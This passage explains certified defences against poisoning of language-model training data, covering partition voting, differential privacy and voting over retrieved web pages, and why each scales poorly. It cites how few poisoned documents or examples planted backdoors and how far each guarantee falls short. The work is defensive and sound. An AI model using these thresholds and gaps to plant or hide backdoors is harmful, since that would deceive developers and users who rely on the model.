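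A rule that uses only the training data can't distinguish rare true examples from false ones that are equally common and equally unusual. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a trusted source or an expert's check of a few examples. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes comparing a medical model's answers with a database of known biomedical relations. This can catch an invented drug interaction, but it will also flag a real one that isn't in the database yet.

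Certificates can at least show where such checks are most useful. For example, a classifier could act on a vote of 90–10 but send a vote of 52–48 to a person to check.

### Which guarantees reach large language models?

The theorem behind partition voting holds for any deterministic learner, including a language model that chooses the next word, but the defence is hard to scale. To tolerate 250 added documents, a defender needs at least 500 models, even if their votes are unanimous. Dividing the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest training set among 500 models would give each about 520 million, or 4% of what the study's smallest model received. All 500 models would also have to process every query, and each word of a long answer would need its own certificate.

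Voting is more realistic for fine-tuning, because the training sets are smaller and the copies can all start from the same pre-trained model. Ninety poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Withstanding that many would take at least 180 fine-tuned copies, and a set of 100,000 examples would give each copy about 555. The guarantee would not cover poison in the shared pre-training data.

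The differential privacy theorem doesn't depend on the size of the model either, but it is hard to use against hundreds of poisoned documents. With a privacy budget of 1, the formula allows 250 of them to reduce the attacker's cost by a factor of e²⁵⁰, which is no protection. To guarantee that they can't halve that cost, the budget would have to be below 0.003, and the noise this requires would probably make the model far less useful.

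Voting takes much less computation when the untrusted data are web pages that a chatbot retrieves for a query, because the chatbot can answer once from each page and take a vote without any retraining. If the answers from ten pages split 8–2, replacing any two pages can't change the result. But if most of the ten pages come from a flood, this guarantee protects the answer those pages give.

For pre-training, developers rely mainly on defences that have no such guarantee. They can limit sources, remove duplicates, filter documents and train against harmful behaviours they already know about. Adding clean data is not a dependable substitute, since Clarke and colleagues found that it can strengthen some backdoors.
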